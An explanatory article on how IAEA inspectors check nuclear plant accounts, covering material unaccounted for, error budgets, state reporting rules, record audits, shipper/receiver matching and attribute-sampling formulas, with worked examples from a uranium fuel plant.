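# How Nuclear Inspectors Use Sampling to Check Operators' Accounts

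## How nuclear accounts are kept and what an inspector must decide

Nuclear material accountancy means measuring and recording how much uranium, plutonium and thorium a plant holds, and how much of each enters and leaves. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons agree not to make any and to accept checks, called safeguards, on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out these checks. Each plant keeps its own accounts, and IAEA inspectors compare a sample of the entries with the actual material.

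### One plant closes its balance

The statistical part of the IAEA's *Safeguards Technical Manual* (1982) sets out the accounts of a simplified plant that makes reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium. Suppose the accounts cover one year. The plant receives 240 tonnes of uranium in 12,000 containers of oxide powder. It produces 238.8 tonnes as fuel pellets and 1.2 tonnes as solid waste. It has 7.2 tonnes of dirty scrap and 4 tonnes of sludge from its grinding machines on hand at both the start and the end of the year.

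The plant keeps one account for all of this, so it forms a single material balance area (MBA). *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the IAEA's model for safeguards agreements under the treaty, usually cited as INFCIRC/153, defines the term. Under paragraph 110, it must be possible to determine the quantity in every transfer into or out of the area, and to determine the stock inside it when necessary.

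Each container is an item. Items form a stratum if they have similar physical and chemical characteristics and their declared values are based on the same accounting method. The powder is one stratum and the pellets are another. The grouping matters because a sample from a uniform group can support a conclusion about the whole group.

At the end of the year the plant has two figures for its stock. The book inventory is the last physical inventory plus everything that has come in since, minus everything that has gone out. The physical inventory is what the staff find when they list and measure the material on hand. Paragraph 111 of INFCIRC/153 gives the difference between the two a name, material unaccounted for (MUF):

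MUF = beginning physical inventory + increases − decreases − ending physical inventory

For the fuel plant, MUF in tonnes is 11.2 + 240.0 − 240.0 − 11.2 = 0. If the staff had found only 11.1 tonnes at the end of the year, MUF would have been 0.1 tonnes, or 100 kg. A negative MUF is an apparent gain of material.

### Why an honest plant rarely reaches zero

Some plants handle nuclear material only as separate, countable items, such as finished fuel assemblies. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), MUF at such a plant should be zero, and any other result points to a problem such as an accounting mistake. The fuel plant, however, handles uranium in bulk, as powder, pellets and sludge, so its staff have to weigh the material and analyse samples of it. Each step adds some error, so MUF is almost never exactly zero.

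The size of the error depends heavily on the kind of material. In the example from the IAEA manual, a single sample of powder has a random sampling error of about 0.05%, while a sample of sludge has one of about 4%. Random errors alone give the plant's MUF a standard deviation of about 61 kg. Scrap and sludge account for about 96% of the variance, although they are a small part of what the plant handles. The glossary also lists the total uncertainty that a well-run plant of each type should be able to achieve, based on operating experience in the 1970s. For uranium fuel fabrication the value is 0.3%, or 720 kg on 240 tonnes. A MUF of 100 kg at this plant would therefore be unremarkable.

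Random error varies from one measurement to the next and tends to average out. Systematic error stays the same over a series of measurements, as when a scale reads slightly high, so repeating the measurement does not reduce it. Some systematic errors last only until staff recalibrate the instrument, while others persist through the whole accounting period.

Systematic errors can account for most of the uncertainty in a plant's MUF even when they are smaller than the random errors on each batch, as another of the manual's examples shows. A small reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel, takes in 400 kg of plutonium in 40 batches. On each batch, the random error has a standard deviation of 0.109 kg and the systematic error 0.044 kg. Over 40 batches, the random errors partly cancel, so their combined standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of batches,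 to about 0.7 kg. The systematic error is the same on every batch, so its standard deviation grows 40-fold, to 1.76 kg. With product and waste included, the plant's MUF has a standard deviation of 2.585 kg, and systematic errors make up more than four fifths of the variance.

The standard deviation of MUF covers only measurement error, not mistakes such as a clerk copying a weight wrongly. The IAEA manual therefore distinguishes the observed MUF from the true MUF, which is what would remain if every measurement were perfect. The true MUF includes unmeasured material, process losses, recording mistakes and anything that somebody has taken. Statistics can show whether measurement error is enough to explain a given MUF. If it is not, the inspector still has to find out which of the other causes is responsible.

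### Who measures, who reports and who verifies

The division of labour dates from 1970, when an IAEA committee worked out the standard agreement. According to the IAEA's *Systems of Accounting for and Control of Nuclear Material*, the basic idea was that a national organization in each state would, as far as possible, lay the foundations for international safeguards.

Paragraph 7 of INFCIRC/153 requires the state to maintain a system of accounting for and control of its nuclear material. Paragraph 32 lists what the system must provide for, including measurements, estimates of their uncertainty, physical inventories and records. In practice the plant operator does most of this work, measuring each transfer, taking the physical inventory and closing the balance. The state's authority then reports the figures to the IAEA under paragraphs 59 to 67.

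The IAEA must verify the state's accounts, and paragraph 7 requires this verification to include independent measurements and observations. Paragraph 74 allows inspectors to examine the records, measure any material under the agreement and check the calibration of the operator's instruments. Paragraph 31 also requires the IAEA to make full use of the state's system and avoid unnecessary duplication. This creates a tension, because the state that supplies the accounts is also the party that might be diverting material. Paragraph 81 partly addresses this by making the intensity of inspection depend, among other things, on how far operators are functionally independent of the state's accounting system.

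Inspectors cannot measure everything, because paragraph 80 caps routine inspection at each plant by a formula based on the amount and enrichment of the material. If the fuel plant's uranium had an enrichment of 4%, inspectors would have at most roughly 250 inspector-days a year to cover the more than 60,000 containers that enter or leave the plant. Paragraph 6 provides for statistical techniques and random sampling, which let inspectors work within this limit.

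### How much is significant

Paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153 sets the objective of safeguards as the timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material. The text gives no number. The IAEA glossary defines a significant quantity (SQ) as the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded. The values in use are:

- 8 kg of plutonium;
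- 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, meaning uranium with an enrichment of 20% or more;
- 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium below 20% enrichment.

These figures allow for unavoidable losses in converting and machining the material, so they are not critical masses. The time a state would need to turn the material into finished metal components also varies. The glossary estimates one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds and three to twelve months for uranium below 20% enrichment.

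A significant quantity of low-enriched uranium contains 75 kg of uranium-235. At 4% enrichment that is 1,875 kg of uranium, so the hypothetical gap of 100 kg at the fuel plant is about a twentieth of a significant quantity. At the reprocessing plant, a significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, which is only 2% of a year's input. The same percentage error is therefore far more serious where the material is plutonium.

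### Two routes for diversion

Suppose somebody at the fuel plant removes 100 kg of uranium from the containers in stock. What the accounts show afterwards depends on the ending inventory.

In diversion into MUF, the staff record what the containers hold after the material is removed. The inventory list is true, and the loss appears in the balance. The diverter relies on measurement error to make the loss look ordinary, and may also try to reduce MUF with entries that are hard to check, such as an exaggerated figure for discarded waste. The IAEA calls such entries "MUF tuners" in its glossary.

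D is the difference between the operator's and the inspector's values, scaled up from the sample to the whole population. In diversion into D, someone removes material but the operator's list still shows the containers' old contents. The list is then false, even if nobody has changed an entry since the removal. The material balance still closes, so only measuring the containers can reveal the loss.

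Leaving measurement error aside, the possibilities look like this:

| Case | Actual ending stock | Recorded ending stock | MUF | Result of measuring the containers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diversion | 11.2 t | 11.2 t | 0 | Agrees with the list |
| Diversion into MUF | 11.1 t | 11.1 t | 0.1 t | Agrees with the list |
| Diversion into D | 11.1 t | 11.2 t | 0 | Some containers fall short |

A diverter can also split the amount between the two routes, so that neither the balance nor the measurements look very wrong.

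Someone who chooses diversion into D must also choose between taking a lot from a few items and taking a little from many. The glossary distinguishes three sizes of defect. In a gross defect, all or most of the declared material is missing. In a partial defect, some fraction of the material remains, and in a bias defect, only a small fraction is missing.

The powder stratum has 12,000 containers, each holding 20 kg of uranium. To collect one significant quantity at 4% enrichment, a diverter could empty 94 containers, take half the contents of 188, or skim 1% from 9,375. An inspector who opens an empty container will almost certainly notice, but if only 94 of the 12,000 are empty, the inspector may never open one. If the diverter skims 9,375 containers, nearly any sample will include some, but a 200 g shortage is hard to tell from measurement error.

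### What the inspector must decide

The inspector has to decide whether the operator's figures can be trusted, and then whether the balance they give is acceptable. The inspector makes the first decision by comparing records and measurements with the material itself, and the second by comparing MUF with its uncertainty. The figures have to be checked first because a MUF of zero is meaningless if the inventory list behind it is false. A large MUF can still be a sign of diversion when the records are good, because in diversion into MUF every container matches its entry.

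Either decision can be wrong, and two probabilities describe the risk. The detection probability is the chance that a plan raises an alarm if somebody has diverted the goal amount in the assumed way. It equals 1 − β, where β is the chance of missing the diversion. To detect a diversion from a sample, the inspector has to select at least one defective item, and the measurement has to reveal the defect. The false alarm probability, α, is the chance that a test raises an alarm when nothing is missing or falsified. Every false alarm requires an investigation, so α is kept low, and the IAEA glossary gives 1% as a typical value.

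Lowering the alarm threshold makes both detection and false alarms more likely. In the reprocessing plant example, MUF has a standard deviation of 2.585 kg. Assuming normally distributed errors, an inspector who raises an alarm when MUF exceeds three standard deviations (7.8 kg) will get a false alarm about once in 700 balances, but will detect a diversion of 8 kg into MUF only about 54% of the time. Lowering the threshold to two standard deviations raises the detection probability to about 86%, but also increases the false alarm rate to roughly one in 44 balances.

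Losses are harder to detect at a plant that handles more material. If the plant processed ten times as many batches with the same instruments and the same calibration throughout, the random errors would grow about threefold, but the systematic errors would grow tenfold. The standard deviation of MUF would then be close to 24 kg, or three significant quantities of plutonium. At the lower of the two thresholds, the chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg would be about 5%. Even if the operator's figures were honest, the balance would provide little evidence about whether a significant quantity was missing.

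For this reason, a figure for MUF is of little use without its uncertainty. Under paragraph 30 of INFCIRC/153, the technical conclusion of the IAEA's verification must be a statement, for each MBA, of the material unaccounted for over a specific period and the limits of accuracy. According to the IAEA manual, large measurement errors would obscure any diversion and make a reasonable judgement about it impossible. The manual also states that, even with good measurements, an observed MUF and its variance are not enough to decide whether somebody has diverted material, so the inspector needs other information.

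## Auditing source records against state reports

Inspectors start with the paperwork when they check an operator's figures, because every number a state reports to the IAEA should trace back to a measurement at a plant.

### One shipment through the books

Suppose a conversion plant, which turns uranium into oxide powder, ships 50 containers to the fuel plant on 12 March. Staff at the conversion plant weigh each container and keep the weighing slips. The net weights add up to 1,137.5 kg of powder. The laboratory analyses samples and finds that the powder is 88.0% uranium, so the shipment contains 1,001.0 kg of uranium. The weighing slips and the laboratory result are the source documents.

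A clerk at the conversion plant records a decrease of 1,001.0 kg in the plant's ledger and writes the same figure on the shipping paper that travels with the containers. The plant sends its figures to the state authority, which puts them into the agreed format and forwards them to the IAEA. The conversion plant's book inventory in the IAEA's database then falls by 1,001.0 kg, and the fuel plant's rises by the same amount when its figures arrive by the same route.

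State reports contain less detail than the plant's own records. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) explains that states report in batches. A batch is a portion of material that the plant handles as one unit for accounting purposes, with a single set of specifications or measurements for its composition and quantity. A batch of 50 containers can therefore appear as one line. The reports also leave out movements inside a material balance area. An inspector who wants to know what one container weighed, or where it was in June, has to consult the plant's records.

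Paragraphs 53 to 58 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model agreement, set out what a facility's records must contain and require them to be kept for at least five years. The accounting records cover every inventory change, every measurement used for the physical inventory and every correction. The operating records cover the calibration of tanks and instruments, sampling and analysis, the steps in taking a physical inventory, and any attempt to trace an accidental loss. The operating records make falsification harder, because a false weight in the ledger also has to fit the calibration data and the record of what the plant was processing that day.

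### What the state reports, and when

Paragraphs 62 to 68 of the IAEA model agreement define the reports and their deadlines:

| Report | Contents | When the state must send it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial report | All nuclear material under the agreement | Within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force |
| Inventory change report (ICR) | Each increase or decrease, batch by batch, with its date, origin and destination | Within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change occurred or the plant established it |
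| Material balance report (MBR) | Beginning inventory, changes, book inventory, ending inventory and MUF | Within 30 days of the physical inventory |
| Physical inventory listing (PIL) | Every batch on hand at the physical inventory | Attached to the MBR |
| Special report | A possible loss above an agreed limit, or an unexpected change in containment that makes unauthorized removal possible | Without delay |

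An inventory change report covers shipments, receipts and, according to the IAEA handbook, changes inside the plant, such as producing plutonium in a reactor or blending uranium of different enrichments.

The state must send its report of the 12 March shipment by 30 April. A shipment on 1 March has the same deadline, so a report can be on time and still arrive 60 days after the shipment. For pure plutonium compounds, which a state could turn into weapon components within weeks, such a report may come too late to serve as a warning. It is still useful because it commits the state to a figure that inspectors can test.

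States need their operators' figures before the IAEA's deadline. US rules, as reproduced by FindLaw, require operators to submit the ICR within 10 days of a receipt.

The format of an inventory change report (ICR) comes from the subsidiary arrangements, the detailed procedures that the IAEA and the state agree on. One version, the IAEA's *Subsidiary Arrangements, General Part* (2017), gives an ICR separate fields for the receiver, the type of change and its date. Another version, the IAEA's fixed-format *Subsidiary Arrangement*, requires the reports from each material balance area to be numbered consecutively, so the IAEA knows that one is missing if report 14 follows report 12.

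A state can also correct an earlier report by including the correction in a later report of the same type, and the IAEA keeps a record of all changes to the data. Without that record, an operator who learned which batches the inspectors had chosen could change the figures for those batches without leaving a trace. Twice a year, the IAEA sends the state a statement of the book inventory for each area, as paragraph 66 of the IAEA model agreement requires. The state can compare this statement with the operator's ledger to find entries that were lost or changed between the plant and the database.

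### Three checks on the records

The IAEA's 1982 manual counts any difference between the reported value and the measured value as a mistake. Comparing entries with their source documents can reveal such mistakes but not measurement errors. If a scale reads 1% high and the clerk copies the reading correctly, the entry will match the weighing slip.

The manual lists three checks on the records:

- Inspectors recalculate the total for each stratum and the MUF that the totals give. They normally check every total.
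- Inspectors compare the receipts, shipments and inventories in the plant's records with the figures in the state's reports. They do this after the inspection and should cover every figure.
- Inspectors trace entries for individual items back to the source data and repeat the calculation. They normally do this for a sample.

Coverage differs because the two checks take different amounts of work. The fuel plant has only a few strata, so recalculating the totals takes little time. But if tracing one entry took five minutes, tracing the entries for a year's roughly 60,000 containers would take about 625 inspector-days, two and a half times the limit for all routine inspection at the plant.

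To trace the entry for one container of powder, the inspector finds the weighing slip, which gives 22.75 kg, and the laboratory result, which gives 88.0% uranium. Multiplying them gives 20.02 kg of uranium, which should match the plant's itemized list. The IAEA manual suggests combining this with a physical check. The inspector picks items at random from the list, locates them, checks the calculation for each and then tests the item itself, perhaps just by tipping the container to feel whether its weight is about right. Checking the records alone could miss a container that someone emptied after it was weighed.

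A sample from the plant's list cannot include a container that staff left off the list, so the manual also provides for counting the items. In one of its examples, a plant holds 1,000 units at the start of the period but records only 900. Someone can then remove the other 100 without affecting MUF, because they were never in the account.

Rounding can cause harmless mismatches between records and reports. If a plant rounds to the nearest kilogram, three batches of 1,001.4 kg appear in its ICRs as 1,001 kg each, or 3,003 kg in total. The unrounded total is 3,004.2 kg, which rounds to 3,004 kg. The IAEA handbook provides for a rounding adjustment in the MBR to cover such differences. An inspector still has to confirm that rounding explains the whole difference.

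### Comparing the shipper's report with the receiver's

A shipment between two plants produces two reports. The conversion plant's ICR shows 1,001.0 kg going to the fuel plant, and the fuel plant's ICR shows the same batch arriving. Pairing the two is called transit matching. If a shipment has no matching receipt, the material may have gone missing on the way or gone somewhere else, or a report may be late.

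The shipper's and receiver's reported figures should agree exactly. Under the reporting rules in the IAEA handbook, the receiver must first report the shipper's figure, even if its own staff have not yet weighed anything. Measurement error therefore cannot explain a mismatch at this stage, so even a small one points to a mistake in someone's records.

The fuel plant then makes its own measurement and finds, say, 1,000.2 kg. The gap of 0.8 kg is a shipper/receiver difference. The plant reports it in another ICR, dated the day it determined the difference, and its book inventory falls to the measured amount. US rules, in the version on CustomsMobile, require receivers to test the material independently, including its weight and enrichment, and to enter the results on their part of the transfer form.

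Whether a 0.8 kg difference matters depends on the accuracy of both measurements. If each plant's figure for the batch has a standard deviation of 0.1%, or about 1 kg, the difference between the two figures has a standard deviation of about 1.4 kg, so 0.8 kg is unremarkable. One empty container would produce a difference of about 20 kg, or about 14 standard deviations.

Small differences become more informative as they accumulate. The fuel plant receives 240 such batches a year. If each were 0.8 kg short, the total would be 192 kg, while random errors alone would give the annual total a standard deviation of only about 22 kg. Theft could explain the shortfall, but so could a slight difference in calibration between the two plants' scales, which would produce the same steady difference. Paragraph 72 of the IAEA model agreement allows inspectors to verify information on the possible causes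 of shipper/receiver differences, and in this case they would start with the scales.

Comparing the shipper's and receiver's figures is useful only if the receiver takes its own measurements. A reactor that receives sealed fuel assemblies cannot weigh the uranium inside them and has to rely on the manufacturer's figure. A plant that handles powder can measure what it receives. If it reported no differences for a year, an inspector might reasonably suspect that its staff were copying the shipper's figures, since two independent measurements of a tonne of powder will rarely agree to the last digit.

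### A copying error, a late report and a false set of records

Suppose a clerk at the conversion plant swaps two digits and writes 1,010.0 kg instead of 1,001.0 kg. If the clerk makes the mistake while copying from the ledger into the report, inspectors will find it when they compare the two. But if the clerk makes it while copying from the source documents into the ledger, the ledger and the report will contain the same wrong figure, and the totals will still add up because they include it. Tracing the entry to its source documents would expose the mistake, but an inspector who traces 20 of the plant's 240 batches has only a one in 12 chance of choosing this one.

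Transit matching is more reliable here if the shipping paper has the correct figure, because the fuel plant then reports a receipt of 1,001.0 kg against a reported shipment of 1,010.0 kg. If the shipping paper is also wrong, the two reports match, and the mistake shows up only when the fuel plant measures 1,000.2 kg, a difference of 9.8 kg, or about seven standard deviations. If nobody found the mistake, the conversion plant's MUF would be 9 kg too low.

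An accidental error in an entry looks the same as a deliberate one. Under the IAEA manual, inspectors plan as if every misstatement were an attempt to hide a diversion, although the manual recognizes that innocent mistakes occur. When inspectors find a discrepancy, the most likely next step, according to the manual, is to calculate its effect on material unaccounted for (MUF).

Every figure in a late report may be correct. Suppose the state authority sends the fuel plant's report on 28 April but doesn't send the conversion plant's until 20 May, 20 days after the deadline. The dates alone show the delay. Transit matching also reveals it, because the IAEA has a receipt with no matching shipment. Until the second report arrives, the database shows the same 1,001.0 kg at both plants. An inspector who visits the conversion plant in early May will find 50 fewer containers than the database shows,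 and will find the reason in the plant's ledger. If both reports are late, the IAEA has nothing to match, and a gap in the report numbering appears only when a later report arrives.

Falsification is harder to find when all the records agree. Suppose the conversion plant keeps five of the 50 containers, holding 100.1 kg of uranium, but writes paperwork for shipping all 50. The weighing slips, ledger, shipping paper and ICR all support a total of 1,001.0 kg, so the stratum totals are correct on paper, the records match the report, and each entry an inspector traces leads to a weighing slip. The plant's MUF does not change either, because the missing containers are recorded as shipped. The inspector also cannot ask to see the shipment, because it has supposedly left.

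Although an inspector at the conversion plant cannot expose this falsification, the fuel plant can do so by counting the containers it receives. It finds 45, measures about 900 kg and reports a difference of about 100 kg, or about 70 standard deviations. The IAEA manual's tests for falsified data apply to material that inspectors can still examine, and the manual notes that complete protection would also require other evidence, such as shipper/receiver differences.

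Now suppose the fuel plant is part of the scheme and reports all 50 containers as received. The two plants' reports match, so every paper check succeeds. But the five missing containers are now on the fuel plant's inventory list, and an inspector can ask to see them. To remove them from the list, the plant has to invent another event. It can claim it used the powder to make pellets, which moves the shortage to the pellet stock, or that the uranium went into waste. It can also record a shipment to a third plant, which must then either join the scheme or report that the material never arrived.

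A state that controls all the plants can keep such a scheme going on paper. It would have to repeat the scheme about 19 times to collect one significant quantity of uranium at 4% enrichment, and each repetition would add to the stock that exists only in the records. The scheme would be detected only if another party's records or a measurement contradicted the state's records. A customer in another country is a useful check because its figures reach the IAEA through a different government.

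The IAEA handbook compares nuclear accountancy with banking. A bank's accounts will show any loss, whoever took the money, provided nobody has tampered with the accounts. The handbook likens some of the national authority's work to an internal audit and the IAEA's verification to an external one. If the state itself falsifies the accounts, the internal audit offers no protection.

### How well states report

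The IAEA says in a guide for states on providing information that the quality and timeliness of declarations significantly affect the efficiency of safeguards. Public figures on either are scarce, but some are available on the scale of the work. Nuclear Engineering International reports that in 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. That is an average of just over two per location.

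The IAEA gives its Board of Governors a detailed Safeguards Implementation Report each year but publishes only a summary statement and some background. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), a response to the report for 2025, discusses access to material and gaps in states' agreements but contains no figures on late or incorrect accounting reports.

The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), which covers the year to June 2025, states that the IAEA processed states' reports and gave feedback in line with its obligations. It does not give the number of reports or of mistakes in them. Some declarations still arrive on paper, and the IAEA has introduced software to reduce manual typing, during which its own staff could make copying errors. The IAEA also routinely prepares a material balance evaluation for every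 plant that handles more than one significant quantity of material in bulk, to test whether a state's declarations are consistent with one another and with the IAEA's measurements.

Inspectors can check a late or inaccurate report, but not a missing one. In March 2026 the head of the IAEA told the Board that Iran was withholding some of the reports and access that its agreement requires (IAEA, 2026). The rules allow some other states not to submit an initial report. In June 2025 the IAEA counted 13 states that still had the original version of the small quantities protocol, an arrangement for states with little or no nuclear material. That version suspends both the duty to submit an initial report and the IAEA's right to carry out verification, and the IAEA no longer draws safeguards conclusions for these states.

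## How many items to check by attribute sampling

A container can be empty even when the records agree, so inspectors also test a sample of the containers. They need to know the smallest sample that gives a good chance of exposing a diversion.

The simplest plans use attribute tests, which classify each item as acceptable or defective. A test can be as crude as tipping a container. The IAEA manual also mentions using a radiation meter to confirm that the container holds uranium of roughly the right enrichment.

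Four quantities determine the sample size for a stratum:

- N, the number of items in the stratum;
- x, the average amount of nuclear material in an item;
- M, the goal amount, whose removal the inspectors want to detect;
- β, the chance they accept of missing that removal.

### From a goal amount to a number of empty containers

The inspectors might pick any false entry on the inventory list, so a diverter who wants M kilograms does best to falsify as few entries as possible. That means emptying M/x containers, where x is the number of kilograms in each container.

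In the IAEA manual's example, M is 1,500 kg of uranium, which is one significant quantity at an enrichment of 5%. Each container holds 20 kg, so a diverter has to empty 75 of the 12,000 containers to take that much. Partial defects are harder to recognize than empty containers, so inspectors need better instruments to detect them.

### The chance of missing every one

Suppose inspectors pick containers at random and never pick the same one twice. The first is sound with probability 11,925/12,000. If it is, the next is sound with probability 11,924/11,999, and so on. Multiplying n of these fractions gives the chance that the whole sample is sound. This is the hypergeometric model, and in general form it reads:

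P(no defects in the sample) = C(N − M/x, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The inspectors want the smallest n for which this probability is no more than β. The equation cannot be solved directly for n, but there is a good approximation, which is easiest to understand by considering the empty containers.

If the inspectors pick 470 containers, they leave 11,530 alone. Any particular empty container is among those with probability 11,530/12,000, or about 96.1%. For the diversion to go unnoticed, all 75 have to be there, and the chance of that is about 0.961 multiplied by itself 75 times, or 5%. Written generally, (1 − n/N) raised to the power M/x should equal β, which gives:

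n = N(1 − β^(x/M))

Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann start from the same relation in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination* and describe their methods as consistent with the IAEA's. For the powder, the formula gives 12,000 × (1 − 0.05^(20/1,500)) = 469.87, which the inspectors round up to 470.

The manual also works through a stratum at a plant that makes mixed-oxide fuel from uranium and plutonium. The amounts there are far smaller:

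| | Uranium powder | Mixed-oxide powder |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the stratum (N) | 12,000 | 360 |
| Material per item (x) | 20 kg uranium | 0.375 kg plutonium |
| Goal amount (M) | 1,500 kg | 8 kg |
| Containers to empty | 75 | 22 |
| Sample size for β = 0.05 | 470 | 48 |
| Share of items sampled | 3.9% | 13.3% |
| Goal amounts in the stratum | 160 | 17 |

The plutonium plant needs a much smaller sample, but inspectors must test a larger share of its containers. That share depends only on how many containers the diverter must empty, and it is larger here because the diverter must empty 22 instead of 75.

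In both cases the sample comes to nearly three containers for each goal amount in the stratum, because the formula is close to n = −ln(β) × Nx/M when M/x is large, and −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. An inspector can use this ratio to check a sampling plan mentally. A plant with twice the material, in containers of the same size, needs twice the sample.

An opinion poll needs hardly more respondents in a large country than in a small one. Polls estimate a percentage, and so do some nuclear inventory checks. Wendelberger (2015), in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, sets out the US Department of Energy's rules as Los Alamos National Laboratory applies them to items without tamper-indicating seals. For Category I material, which has the strictest requirement, a sample with no defects must give 95% confidence that at least 97% of the items are good. That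 takes 63 items out of 100, but only 99 out of either 15,000 or ten million.

The same rule requires a sample of 98 for 12,000 items. But 3% of the fuel plant's powder containers is 360, and they hold 7,200 kg of uranium, nearly five goal amounts. If someone emptied only 75, a sample of 98 would include at least one of them about 46% of the time. A fixed percentage may suit a laboratory checking the quality of its own inventory, but not an inspector looking for a fixed quantity of material, because the same percentage represents more material as the stock grows.

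The choice of β matters as well. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection*, describe how the IAEA sets it: the accepted chance of missing a diversion is higher where a state has more credibility and the type of facility is less sensitive. For the 12,000 containers, the formula gives:

| Detection probability (1 − β) | Containers to check |
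|---|---|
| 50% | 111 |
| 80% | 255 |
| 90% | 363 |
| 95% | 470 |
| 99% | 715 |

Raising the detection probability from 90% to 99% nearly doubles the number of items inspectors must check. An inspectorate that accepts a 50% chance of detection at a low-risk plant needs less than a quarter of the sample required for 95%.

### Why one defect counts as detection

All these figures assume a zero-acceptance plan, in which even one defect in the sample counts as a detection. According to the IAEA manual, inspectors use this plan to keep the sample as small as possible. If they reacted only to two or more defects, they would have to check about 740 containers of powder to keep the same 95% chance of detection.

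However, innocent mistakes also set off the alarm. If an honest plant has wrongly listed ten empty containers as full, a sample of 470 will include at least one of them about a third of the time. Ordinary measurement error is less of a problem, because inspectors count a container as defective only if the discrepancy is too large for the combined errors of the plant's measurement and the inspector's test to explain.

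"Detection" here therefore means only that the inspectors have found something they must follow up. The manual describes two options: checking every item in the stratum, which is generally impossible, and giving the operator time to improve the data before another inspection. More likely, inspectors will estimate the effect on MUF by multiplying the discrepancies they found by the ratio of unchecked to checked items. One empty container among 470 suggests about 25 more among the other 11,530, or some 490 kg of uranium. That is a third of the goal amount, although an estimate based on one container is very uncertain.

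### Spreading the diversion over several strata

Each sample size above is calculated for a diverter who takes the whole goal amount from one stratum. A real diverter would probably spread the theft over several. Taking only 400 kg from the powder would mean emptying 20 containers instead of 75, and the sample of 470 would then have only a 55% chance of including at least one of them.

The manual's answer is to work out a sample for every stratum, using the full 1,500 kg each time. For the fuel plant the plan looks like this:

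| Stratum | Items | Uranium per item | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxide powder | 12,000 | 20 kg | 470 |
| Pellets | 47,760 | 5 kg | 475 |
| Solid waste | 2,770 | 0.43 kg | 3 |
| Dirty scrap, at each of two inventories | 1,800 | 4 kg | 15 |
| Sludge, at each of two inventories | 800 | 5 kg | 8 |

The total is 994 items out of nearly 68,000. In one of the manual's examples, the diverter takes 400 kg of powder, 1,000 kg of pellets and 100 kg of scrap from one of the two inventories. The chance of escaping notice in each stratum is:

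- powder: 20 empty containers, (1 − 470/12,000)^20 = 0.450;
- pellets: 200 empty containers, (1 − 475/47,760)^200 = 0.136;
- scrap: 25 empty containers, (1 − 15/1,800)^25 = 0.811.

If the inspectors took only the scrap sample, they would probably find nothing. But the diverter has to escape detection in all three strata, and the inspectors draw the samples independently, so the overall probability of escape is the product of the probabilities for each stratum. That product is 0.049, just under the planned 0.05.

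The manual also divides the 1,500 kg over five strata in two other ways and gets 0.044 and 0.043. Both calculations use 4 kg for a container of sludge, but the manual's list gives 5 kg. With 5 kg, the results are about 0.047 and 0.048, so the conclusion still holds.

This follows from the formula. If the inspectors use it to set the sample in a stratum, then 1 − n/N in that stratum equals β^(x/M). Someone who takes an amount m from the stratum has to empty m/x containers and escapes detection there with probability β^(m/M), which does not depend on the size of the containers. Multiplying these probabilities over all the strata adds the exponents, and since the amounts taken add up to M, the overall probability of escaping detection is β. Rounding each sample up to a whole number makes this probability slightly lower.

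Each kilogram taken reduces the diverter's chance of escaping detection by about 0.2%, wherever it comes from. Waste containers hold little, so inspectors check few of them, but a diverter would have to empty a great many to gain much. Sanborn (1981), in *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification*, values this uniform effect and keeps it when proposing smaller samples for more precise measurements. A derivation from game theory leads to almost the same plan, with 479 containers of powder and 477 of pellets.

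The protection fails if inspectors leave out a stratum that looks unimportant. If they skipped the scrap, they would check 30 fewer containers in the year but leave 7.2 tonnes of uranium unchecked at each inventory. That is nearly five times the goal amount, and the diverter could take all 1,500 kg from the scrap without any risk of detection by the sampling.

### How good the approximation is

The formula simplifies the hypergeometric equation by giving every empty container the same chance of being left out of the sample, regardless of how many others are left out. Each one left out actually makes it slightly less likely that the next will be too. The true chance of missing them all is therefore a little below β, and the formula gives a slightly larger sample than necessary.

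Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, measured the excess as part of a review of the IAEA's statistical methods. In every case relevant to safeguards, the exact calculation gave the same sample size as the formula or one up to three items smaller. In the examples above, the exact answer for the powder is 469 instead of 470. For the mixed-oxide containers, it is 45 instead of 48 if the diverter empties 22.

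A difference of three hardly matters when the test is tipping a container. It matters more when each item needs a laboratory analysis, and Krieger and Burr recommend the exact method for cases where samples are expensive. It also matters more in small strata. Suppose a store holds 30 cans with 0.5 kg of plutonium each. Taking 8 kg means emptying 16 of them, more than half. The formula calls for six cans, but four are enough, because the chance that four random cans are all full is only 3.7%. An inspector who put a sample of four into the formula would calculate a 10% chance of missing the diversion and wrongly conclude that the plan was too weak. The manual warns of this error and gives a closer approximation for such cases:

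n = ½(1 − β^(x/M))(2N − M/x + 1)

Lee and colleagues, who work at South Korea's safeguards agency, reached a similar conclusion using the inventory list from a past inspection of a fuel fabrication plant. Their exact method gave smaller samples than the approximation, both overall and for the more precise tests. They trace the approximation to a time when inspectors had to work out sample sizes on hand-held calculators, a constraint that matters little now. Picard and Stirpe (1985), in *Improved Sample Size Determination for Attributes and Variables Sampling*, had already used computer simulation to avoid the approximations, and found that the conservative ones then in use could be expensive.

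Another shortcut treats each pick as if the inspectors put the container back before choosing again, and for the powder it gives a sample of 478 containers. Both shortcuts err toward too large a sample, so the smaller answer is the better one, but which is smaller depends on the stratum. *Comparison Sample Size Calculation Algorithms* (1997) points out that inspectors do not always know in advance which shortcut fits, so they often have to calculate both.

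An approximation can also give too small a sample, as Wendelberger notes in a 2022 paper with the same title as the earlier one. In the earlier paper's example of the percentage rule, a defect rate of 3% among 78 items means 2.34 defective items, which is impossible. Software will still accept that number and return a sample size of 56. Wendelberger instead assumes a 66% probability of two defective items and a 34% probability of three, and finds that the sample size has to be 58.

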